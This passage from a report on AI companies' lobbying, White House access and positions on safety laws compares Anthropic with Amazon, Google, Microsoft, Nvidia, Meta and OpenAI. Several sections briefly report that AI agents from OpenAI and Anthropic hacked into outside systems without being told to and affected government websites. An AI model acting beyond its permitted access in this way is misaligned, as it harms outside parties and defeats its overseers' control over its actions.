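American reports are better for following money over time than the European records, which are more useful for studying access. For example, researchers could count the meetings on AI that Amazon, Google and Meta had with the European Commission before and after Amazon and Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023. If meetings increased for Amazon and Google but not for Meta, that would be evidence that a stake in an AI lab increases contact with officials. However, the EU was negotiating its AI Act that year, so every large developer had reason to ask for meetings.

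The European data have serious limits as well. Organizations estimate their own lobbying costs, and few officials check the estimates. A meeting's listed subject may be as vague as "digital policy". Phone calls and chance conversations can go unrecorded, as they do in Washington.

### Whether business ties leave a trace

The spending totals fit Olson's account of free-riding. When the federal government began to threaten the labs' businesses, the labs spent much more on lobbying, while most of their partner companies spent no more than before. We would expect this if Amazon and Google left Anthropic to defend itself.

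The same totals also fit other explanations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had large lobbying teams, which could shift time from taxes or patents to AI without raising total spending. Meta's total did not rise either, and it has no stake in Anthropic that could explain this. The labs' lobbying may also have grown because it had been so small. Stan notes that both labs were approaching their stock market debuts, which is a good reason to build a Washington office whatever their investors do.

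A modest effect would not show up in the lobbying totals. Suppose Amazon spent $200,000 a quarter on defending Anthropic. That would equal a tenth of Anthropic's own lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, enough to be of real help. But it would be less than 5% of Amazon's total, which already varies by more than that amount from quarter to quarter. Lobbying budgets also don't grow in line with what a company has at stake. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price at the time of its listing would have cost Amazon about 90 times what it spent on all its lobbying in 2025.

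The bills named in Amazon's and Anthropic's lobbying reports overlap less than Jiao's findings would predict. In its consumer protection and computing entries for late 2025, Amazon named two AI bills, the CREATE AI Act and a bill on competition among the Pentagon's AI and cloud suppliers. Neither appears in Anthropic's report for the following quarter. Both companies lobbied on export controls and the annual defense bill, but so do many others. Two reports from different quarters are a small sample, though, and at least one of Anthropic's bills did not exist when Amazon filed.

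Google's election spending in California and Amazon's and Google's support for Chamber of Progress are the most useful evidence in these records. In both cases, money from Anthropic's largest shareholders went to the side opposing AI safety rules of the kind Anthropic supports. The two companies might have opposed such rules more strongly if they had no stake in Anthropic, and the filings can't rule that out.

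Better disclosure would make several of the theoretical predictions testable.

| Extra disclosure | What researchers could test with it |
|---|---|
| The side a company takes on each bill | Whether a partner company moves towards its lab's position after it invests |
| Money or staff time spent on each bill | Whether partner companies leave rules that affect only the lab to the lab |
| Executives' calls and meetings with senior officials, by date and subject | Whether partner companies contact officials more often when their lab is in trouble |
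| Each member's funding of a trade association, and any recorded dissent | Whether companies use associations to oppose rules that their lab supports |
| Shares, loans and contracts that a bill or decision would affect | Whether officials knew about a company's interest in a lab when they took its advice |

Amazon can currently write "artificial intelligence safety" on a federal lobbying report without mentioning that it owns part of Anthropic. The largest companies could easily disclose such business ties, since they already track these holdings for their accounts. Some American states already require other details about lobbying. Iowa requires lobbyists to declare whether they are for, against or undecided on a bill, and Wisconsin requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report how they divide their time among the main bills.

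## What guest lists, dinners and public meetings show

Lobbying reports leave out most contact between chief executives and the president, but some of it happens on camera, and reporters often obtain the guest lists for the rest. The table lists five of the occasions between September 2025 and September 2026 when executives from the partner companies, Meta or the two labs met the president or his senior officials.

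| Date | Event | Executives present | Absences | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 4, 2025 | White House technology dinner | Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | The guest list did not include Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Andy Jassy or Jeff Bezos | Investment in the United States |
| December 4, 2025 | Meetings with officials and senators | Amodei (Anthropic) | Not a group event | AI policy and export controls |
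| September 24, 2026 | State dinner for Xi Jinping | Bezos (Amazon), Pichai, Huang (Nvidia), Zuckerberg, Altman | Amodei; press accounts do not mention Nadella | Relations with China |
| September 27 or 28, 2026 | Private dinner with Trump | Amodei | Not a group event | Unclear; Trump had rejected safeguards that Amodei wanted |
| September 29, 2026 | White House lunch on AI | Bezos, Pichai, Nadella, Huang, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Amodei | Altman | A voluntary safety accord |

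Two of Trump's exchanges with executives at the 2025 dinner were about business rather than AI safety. He asked how much they planned to invest in the country, and Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Trump also congratulated Pichai on a court ruling that week that let Google keep its Chrome browser.

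*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes Amodei's meetings that December as an attempt to repair relations with the administration. Amodei argued for strict export controls on chips. In the same week, Nvidia's Huang took the opposite view in discussions with Trump and Republican lawmakers. Nvidia had promised to invest in Anthropic only about two weeks earlier.

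Amodei was also missing from the state dinner for China's president. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) reports that Huang, Elon Musk and Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, sat at Trump's table while Vice President JD Vance sat elsewhere.

Within four days, Amodei had dinner alone with Trump. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the dinner on Sunday, September 27, while *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) puts it on the Monday.

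Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained a list of 31 people who had accepted invitations to the lunch that Tuesday. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* names 29 of them, ten officials and nineteen people from business. The list shows who planned to come, and actual attendance may have differed. For example, Barmann counts Altman among the guests, but Isenstadt and Curi expected him to be at OpenAI's conference in San Francisco, where he gave a speech that day.

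### What a meeting can do for each side

Small working meetings are the best setting for passing on information, and state dinners are a poor one, because officials at a working meeting can ask questions and bring technical staff. The administration's AI task force and six companies discussed safety rules and recent AI discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography when they met on December 3, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

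An invitation or a good seat can show favor, and rivals notice it, but hosts also have other reasons for their seating plans. Musk's factory in Shanghai makes nearly half of the cars Tesla sells, and Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, had lost billions of dollars to restrictions on its sales to China. Both men were obvious choices for a table with Xi, whatever Trump thought of their views on AI. Absence is also ambiguous. Musk missed the 2025 dinner but said he had been invited.

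Making a promise at a public event can also make a company more likely to keep it, since breaking it would be embarrassing. This works only if outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. Zuckerberg's $600 billion spending promise is hard to check because Meta decides which spending counts towards it. It would be much easier to check a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date.

Politicians also benefit from these events. After the 2026 lunch, Trump held a press briefing outside the West Wing with the executives around him and boasted that "the biggest people in the world" had signed the accord, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He was under pressure to act on AI, so being seen with the executives helped him even if the accord changed nothing. Executives who appear with the president do him a favor and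 may hope for one in return.

Group events and private meals suit different purposes. If 31 guests share the time equally at a two-hour lunch, each has less than four minutes to speak, and competitors hear every word, so guests are unlikely to ask for help with a contract or complain about a rival. A group is useful for reaching an agreement that each company will accept only if the others do. A private dinner gives one executive hours of the president's attention and lets them bargain, but outsiders rarely learn what they discussed. Brown and Huang's visitor-log study did not separate the two kinds of event, so it can't show which is worth more to a company.

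The distinction is less clear in practice because many private conversations happen at large events. The most consequential one in this period took place at a state dinner.

### How a conversation at dinner became an accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on how AI companies should check the safety of their own models. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

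Pressure for a response had been growing. Before the lunch, CNA's *Trump to host Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, other AI execs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their AI agents had hacked into outside systems without being told to. Amodei had published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and he and Altman had both asked the UN Security Council for international coordination. Trump dismissed such fears as a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also opposed a pause or heavy regulation.

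Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to the state dinner on September 24. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives the sequence:

1. Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at the dinner, and the idea came out of their conversation.
2. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump.
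3. He sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Huang helped win support for it, and two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.
4. The executives agreed to the accord at the lunch on September 29, and Trump published it that evening.

The account is fairly reliable. Gold had one main source and two who confirmed the story, and Politico's reporters then spoke to five people who knew about the meeting. But all of them were anonymous, and some may have wanted to give Zuckerberg more credit or blame than he deserved. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

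The accord was close to what Zuckerberg already wanted. He had argued that labs could be trusted to control their own pace, while Altman wanted shared standards that included agreed triggers for slowing development. The accord provides for shared standards but sets no such triggers. This looks like successful agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often.

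The episode is weaker evidence that Zuckerberg changed anyone's mind. Trump and Johnson already preferred self-regulation but lacked a text that the industry would sign. Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which lobbyists do work for officials who already agree with them, fits this case well. Without Zuckerberg's draft, the White House might have written something similar, though probably not within five days.

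### What the signers promised

Six executives signed the safety accord alongside Trump: Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

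- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
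- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty or penalties, but it leaves open the possibility of making these measures law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The signers and their allies interpreted it differently. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, so we can't tell from that phrase alone how much more either man wanted.

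The original text had no dates. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's task force adopted a charter in mid-October. In December, the task force agreed on a timetable with the six companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
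| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to audit against, because the minimum standards, which the companies will write themselves, are due a month after the hiring deadline. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting.

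The officials on the task force also have other powers over these companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his three deputies is Emil Michael, a senior official at the Pentagon, which is still in dispute with Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. A company might therefore feel pressure to meet a voluntary deadline. Anthropic signed, but the commission still demanded testimony from its executives less than a month later.

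### Why the accord does not cover Amazon and Microsoft

Bezos and Nadella attended the lunch, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed the accord. It places no obligation, even a moral one, on either company, and the December deadlines do not apply to them. The White House did not list either company as attending the December meeting.

Amazon and Microsoft both still sell models that the accord covers. When Amazon offers Claude on its cloud, Anthropic's promises apply to how Anthropic develops and checks the model. They do not cover Amazon's own Nova models, Microsoft's MAI models, or safeguards that a cloud company adds or removes when it resells another company's model.

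Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the agreement on frontier models. Lawyers at either company may have wanted more time with a text that was only days old, or the companies may have seen little benefit in new promises when the public was worried about other companies' models. The reason is probably not that they are better known for cloud services, since Nvidia is better known for chips and it signed. Amazon sent its founder instead of Jassy, its chief executive, but that is also unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI's president signed for OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing.

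The signatures are a small test of whether business ties shape positions on safety.

| Company | Tie to Anthropic | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns 13.4%; supplier and reseller | Yes |
| Amazon | Owns 14.6%; supplier and reseller | No |
| Nvidia | Small stake; chip supplier | Yes |
| Microsoft | Small stake; supplier and reseller | No |
| Meta | No stake | Yes, and wrote the draft |

The stakes are the shares each company held when Anthropic listed in November, a few weeks after the lunch. One of Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders signed the accord and the other did not, and the two with small stakes split the same way. Microsoft had a much larger stake in OpenAI, which signed, but Microsoft did not. A stake in a lab that signed was therefore not enough to make a company sign. Because the accord asks for so little, a company's signature is weaker evidence of its views on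 safety than its position on a binding law would be.

### Gifts for the inauguration and the ballroom

Companies can also fund projects that matter to a president but fall outside the limits on election donations. Federal law does not cap gifts to an inaugural committee and allows companies to give directly, which they cannot do for a federal candidate. The committee must publish the names of donors who give $200 or more.

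The rules for the new White House ballroom are even looser. Trump is raising private money for it through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall. In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors without saying how much each had given.

| Company | Inauguration in January 2025 | Ballroom |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $1m, plus free streaming worth a reported $1m | On the list; amount not public |
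| Google | $1m | On the list; $22m came from a YouTube legal settlement |
| Microsoft | Pledged $1m | On the list; amount not public |
| Nvidia | $1m | Not on the list, but Huang confirmed a gift |
| Meta | $1m | On the list; amount not public |
| OpenAI | $1m from Altman personally | Not on the list |
| Anthropic | No reported gift | Not on the list |

Google's $22 million was part of a settlement with Trump, who had sued YouTube for suspending his account after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so it is debatable whether to call it a gift. It was more than one and a half times what Google spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The inauguration gifts were small by comparison. Amazon gave $1 million in cash, less than a quarter of what it spent on lobbying in an average three months.

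Comparing company gifts to Trump's 2017 and 2025 inaugurations gives little reason to connect them with AI investments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave in 2017, before any of them had invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, and gave more in 2025, after they had invested. But Meta, which had no stake in either lab, also increased its giving, from nothing to $1 million. A wish to be on good terms with the new president would explain the increase at all four companies.

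It is hard to tell whether the donations led to access, because all five large companies gave and no similar company refused. Anthropic is the closest comparison. It made no reported gift to either project, but Amodei, its chief executive, still had dinner alone with the president, so a gift was not a condition of access at that level. A gift might still have brought an invitation sooner. OpenAI's leaders were at the White House in September 2025, a year before Amodei's dinner, and Altman had given to the inauguration. But OpenAI also had a friendlier relationship with the administration, which could account for both the gift and the invitation.

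### Whether access follows agreement

Some of these events support the idea that the administration rewards companies that agree with it. Amodei, the best-known advocate of stricter rules, did not attend either of the large dinners. Zuckerberg and Huang, who favored light regulation, sat beside Trump at the September lunch.

Amodei's private dinner with Trump is the clearest evidence against the idea that access depends on agreeing with the president. In the weeks before it, Amodei had called for a slowdown and Trump had ridiculed the idea. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to do so on September 25. Trump had also rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei still got more of the president's time that week than most of the executives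 who agreed with Trump.

Altman had also called for more government oversight and was still a guest at the state dinner, so disagreement about regulation was evidently not enough to keep an executive out.

A company's importance explains the pattern at least as well as its agreement with the administration does. By September 2026 Anthropic was about to list its shares at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, its models had broken into outside systems, and an industry safety agreement without it would have looked unconvincing. Trump therefore had good reasons to see Amodei whether or not he liked him. The court ruling may have made the invitation easier, because it gave the administration the stronger position in the dispute. Barmann's suspicion that the dinner was more about showing deference to Trump than about policy is plausible, but it is a guess.

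Agreement may matter more for what an executive gets out of a meeting. Zuckerberg's views were close to Trump's and Johnson's, and his draft became the accord, while Amodei, whose views were not close to theirs, signed a document that did not slow anything down. But Amodei had dinner with Trump before he signed, so access may have helped produce agreement.

Five events are a small sample, and they leave out meeting requests that officials turned down. An executive with no recorded visits may have been refused repeatedly or may never have asked.

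### Whether a partner's access helps its lab

Anthropic's treatment suggests that partner companies did not use their access on behalf of the labs they invest in. Google and Microsoft executives attended the 2025 dinner, and Bezos of Amazon, Pichai of Google and Huang of Nvidia attended the state dinner with Trump and Xi. Between the two dinners, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department restricted its models. Anthropic lost its appeal the day after the state dinner. A dinner could hardly have changed a court's ruling, but the administration could have settled the case at any time.

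The partners may still have defended Anthropic privately and failed, or the government might have treated it more harshly without them. Someone at the state dinner might have suggested that Trump meet Amodei, who received his own dinner a few days later. But no public account credits a partner with arranging that dinner, and Anthropic had been arranging its own meetings in Washington since at least the previous December.

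The accord offers the strongest case that Nvidia's investment in Anthropic helped the lab politically. Huang helped gather support for the accord, which included Anthropic alongside its competitors in a project the president cared about. By December, Anthropic was discussing safety controls with a task force that included a senior Pentagon official. As an investor, Nvidia had an interest in that outcome. But Huang was helping with a draft by Zuckerberg, who had no stake in Anthropic, and the accord would have needed Amodei's signature to look credible even without Nvidia's investment.

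A partner company's political access can also work against a lab, because the company pursues its own interests, which may or may not include the lab's. In meetings in December 2025, Huang opposed Anthropic's position on export controls. Jassy's calls in June 2026 preceded the restriction of Anthropic's models.

### What visibility costs

Being seen with the president can also lose a company support. In October 2026, less than a month after the lunch, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported, under a headline ending in "please shut up", that AI leaders were becoming a political liability. Its sources were close to both the White House and Congress, and people in both parties wished the executives would behave more like the heads of other large industries.

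According to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the same reporting, politicians had several separate complaints:

- Executives kept warning about catastrophe instead of persuading the public that AI was useful, and they swung between promises of prosperity and predictions of doom.
- Anthropic had withheld information about incidents in which its models affected government websites.
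- OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting contradictory proposals for legislation.
- AI billionaires had grown close to Trump, and Democrats were using this against them.

Only the last complaint is about access itself. The others are about what executives say or fail to say, and a company could address them by speaking more carefully while keeping all its meetings. The complaint about Trump is harder to address, because the Democratic committee chairs who take over in January will still be able to see a photograph taken at the White House in September.

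The evidence for this harm is thin so far. Curi's sources were unnamed, and irritation among congressional staff does not mean a company has lost a vote or a contract. Officials who wish an executive would talk less may still take that executive's calls. The accord creates a useful comparison for 2027, because Google and Nvidia signed it and Amazon and Microsoft did not. If Democratic chairs treat Google and Nvidia more harshly than the other two, association with Trump's accord could be one reason, but so could Google's antitrust cases and Nvidia's sales to China.

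## Company positions on AI safety laws compared

Companies' positions on proposed laws are better evidence of their views than the White House accord, because a company that supports a law may later have to obey it. Since 2024, the partner companies, Meta and the two labs have been able to take sides on five American measures and two European ones. Anthropic's investors have rarely sided with it on the American measures, and Google directly opposed Anthropic in Massachusetts.

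### What the measures require

- **SB 1047**, a California bill of 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down, as Lovely (2024) explains in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.
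- **SB 53**, the law California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A press release from the California State Senate describes it as turning promises that the labs had already made into legal duties.
- **The RAISE Act** requires developers of large models in New York to set out safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025, according to Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.
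- **The federal ban** would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove it from a tax bill (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) has the details).
- **The Massachusetts proposal** of 2026 would make leading labs undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days.
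- **The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.
- **The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

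The federal ban has had several successors. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the annual defense bill in December 2025, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It included disclosure requirements like California's and $100 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far.

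The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject that part, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Demand Progress, which campaigns against preemption, argues that companies could describe almost any rule on a model's behavior as a rule on its "development", because most safety work happens during training. The two representatives have since written another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The seven companies' positions on these later drafts are mostly unknown, so the comparison below uses the 2025 ban.

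### Who took which side

In the table, "own" means that the company took the position itself in a statement, letter or signature, "association" means that a trade group it belongs to took the position, and "press" means that journalists reported it. "None known" means that no position appears in the public record.

| Measure | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
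| SB 1047 | Cautiously favorable after amendments (own) | Against (association) | Against unless amended (own) | Neutral (press) | None known | Against (own) | Against (press) |
| SB 53 | For (own) | Against (association) | Against (association) | None known | None known | Mildly for, once passed (own) | Disputed; asked California to defer to federal standards (own) |
| RAISE Act, before signing | Critical (press) | Against (association) | Against (association) | Against (association) | None known | Against (association) | None known |
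| Federal ban, 2025 | Against (own) | For (press) | For (press) | For (press) | Unclear; Huang criticized state-by-state rules (press) | For (press) | For (press) |
| Massachusetts proposal | For (own) | Against an earlier text (association) | Against (press) | None known | None known | Against an earlier text (association) | Against (own) |
| EU code of practice | Signed (own) | Signed (own) | Signed (own) | Signed (own) | None known | Refused (own) | Signed (own) |
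| Paris Call | Signed (own) | None known | Did not sign (press) | Signed (own) | None known | Did not sign (press) | Signed (own) |

Many of the entries come from *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a compilation on the forum LessWrong, and from the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Both favor stricter rules than most of the companies do. They disagree in places, such as on SB 53, where the LessWrong compilation lists OpenAI as an opponent and the Future of Life Institute lists it as having no public stance. OpenAI had effectively opposed the bill by writing to Newsom to ask that California align with federal and global standards instead of adding its own requirements.

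Meta's entry for SB 53 is also debatable, because the company called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. A company gives up very little by praising a bill at that stage, and the praise does nothing to help it pass. A political group tied to OpenAI's president did much the same in May 2026, when it praised an Illinois AI audit law that had just passed (Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*).

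A company's position on SB 1047 could look different depending on the source. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral, though it preferred a national law. But Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Microsoft, like Google and Meta, had sent lawmakers a long letter about the bill. Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A state assembly committee's records list Google as opposed unless amended and Meta only as having "concerns" (Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*), although Meta's letter was just as hostile.

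Microsoft's published documents also don't show its reported support for the federal ban on state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares the companies' submissions to the White House's AI plan in early 2025. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned preemption, and Amazon complained about a patchwork of state laws without asking Congress to override them. By the summer, however, Bloomberg Government described the ban as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the LessWrong compilation cites a report that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported it. The published documents alone would not have distinguished Microsoft's position from that of Anthropic, which was lobbying Congress to reject the ban.

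The "association" entries are the weakest evidence of a company's position. The trade group TechNet opposed both California bills and asked for a pause on state laws about frontier models. Its members included Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but also Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in its own name. Any other member could also have disagreed with the group. Membership is slightly better evidence for New York's RAISE Act, because three groups with overlapping members opposed it and because Google's parent company and Meta concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like it (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025)). But the spending records do not show which side each company took.

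### Whether Anthropic's investors agree with it more often

If owning a stake in an AI lab makes a company more likely to take that lab's position, Amazon, Google and Microsoft should side with Anthropic more often than Meta does. Nvidia has taken too few positions outside chip policy to be included.

Anthropic took a clear side on five of the seven measures. It supported SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal, opposed the federal ban, and signed both European documents. It was lukewarm about SB 1047, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, criticized the RAISE Act before it became law. The counts below leave out those two measures because agreement with Anthropic on them would be hard to define. They also leave out Google's and Meta's absence from the Paris Call, since a company can decline to sign a declaration without opposing its contents.

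| Which positions count | Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed with Anthropic | Meta agreed with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Own statements, signatures and press reports | 4 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The same, plus trade associations | 4 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| As in the first row, but only after the company invested | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| As in the first row, but only American measures | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

The first row fits the idea that ownership matters, but the difference is well within what chance would produce. If the row's five agreements were spread at random among its 11 cases, Meta would get one or none of them in 95 of 165 possible arrangements, or about 58% of the time. That calculation treats the cases as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because companies watch one another and share lobbyists and trade groups.

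Three of the investors' four agreements are signatures on the EU code, and the fourth is Microsoft's signature on the Paris Call. Signing the code is a much smaller concession than supporting a new law, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signing makes it easier to show compliance. Signing the Paris Call is an even smaller concession. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

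On American measures, none of the four positions that the investors took, directly or according to the press, matched Anthropic's. Meta's positions did not match either, apart from its late praise for SB 53.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers and owns no stake in it, yet it agreed with Anthropic on the EU code and the Paris Call, two of the four measures where OpenAI's position is clear. The investors agreed with Anthropic at the same rate. Both labs also endorsed the Illinois audit law, SB 315, which trade groups opposed. Being a frontier lab with an existing safety program may therefore explain as much about a company's position as owning shares in another lab.

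The comparison is also limited because Amazon has not publicly taken a position in its own name on any of the four state measures. It may have held back out of respect for a lab in which it had invested billions, because its own models are less prominent and the bills mattered less to it, or because its trade associations were already lobbying on them. Its silence is consistent with all three explanations. Timing complicates the comparison for Microsoft, which had taken two of the three positions counted for it before it agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025.

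The test also has a flaw. An investor gains from Anthropic's profits, so if Anthropic supports a rule that costs it money, a shareholder who cares only about returns should want the rule defeated. A stake should bring the investor's position closer to Anthropic's on measures that threaten the lab and that it opposes, such as a ban on its models. On measures the lab asks for, the stake may have no effect or even push their positions apart.

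### Whether the investors changed Anthropic's position

Investors could also influence the labs they fund, which is the direction of influence that Bertrand and colleagues found in their study of political donations. Lovely raised this possibility in 2024, shortly after Anthropic, which had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, asked California to soften SB 1047. In an early letter, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to remove enforcement of safety duties before any harm occurred and instead make developers liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted the state to drop a proposed agency for frontier models.

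The legislature accepted many of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Safety groups had hoped for more from the company, and a researcher at one of the leading labs told Lovely that the first letter had annoyed safety colleagues.

Anthropic endorsed mandatory disclosure in California in 2025, annual outside audits in Illinois in May 2026 and independent tests of its models in Massachusetts two months later. Over the same period, Amazon's and Google's combined investment in the company grew from $6 billion to tens of billions. This suggests that the investors were not moving Anthropic towards their own views, since their influence should have grown with their stakes. The LessWrong compilation concluded in September 2025 that Anthropic basically opposed any regulation going beyond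 transparency, but that was out of date within a year.

This does not rule out some influence from investors. Anthropic might have moved faster without them. Its models also became much more capable in those two years, which could have changed its executives' minds regardless of what Amazon and Google wanted. But Lovely's suspicion fits the company's behavior in 2024 far better than its behavior since.

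### The split over Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal is the clearest case of an investor working against Anthropic on a safety law. Google, the investor, and Anthropic took opposite sides on a measure aimed specifically at frontier developers, so both almost certainly cared about it.

An earlier, milder version of the proposal would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they were complying with the law. On July 1, 2026, two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), wrote to the Massachusetts legislature to oppose it. CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The associations argued that nobody had yet established standards, licenses or oversight for AI auditors, so companies would have to comply with a process that did not exist. They asked the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do.

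The Massachusetts House passed an economic development bill on July 8 by 148 votes to 2, with no rules for frontier AI. On July 24 the Senate replaced the text with its own, which included such rules and went further than the version the associations had attacked. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes two separate duties.

1. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether a developer was following its own safety guidelines and making the disclosures that the law requires. Illinois already has a rule like this.
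2. At least every 120 days, outside evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous the developer's models were, whatever its guidelines said. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

The evaluators' findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. No American state has a rule like the second one.

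Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also backed it. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) found broad support for the rules in a poll of 1,264 registered voters that Anthropic paid for. The results were due out four days before the Senate acted. Voters probably do favor safety testing, but the poll is weak evidence of how much they care about it, because one side of the dispute paid for it and few people have studied the subject.

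OpenAI objected first. In letters on August 18 and 19, it asked Massachusetts legislators to copy the Illinois law, which it had endorsed. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. He also said the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks lawmakers feared. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments.

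The comparison with car engines is partly fair, since testing a model for catastrophic abilities takes far more work than checking paperwork. The warning about delays is less convincing, because the proposal sets a fixed timetable for reviews and gives the state no power to stop development. Any delay would probably come from the developer's own preparations or its fear of what the evaluators might publish.

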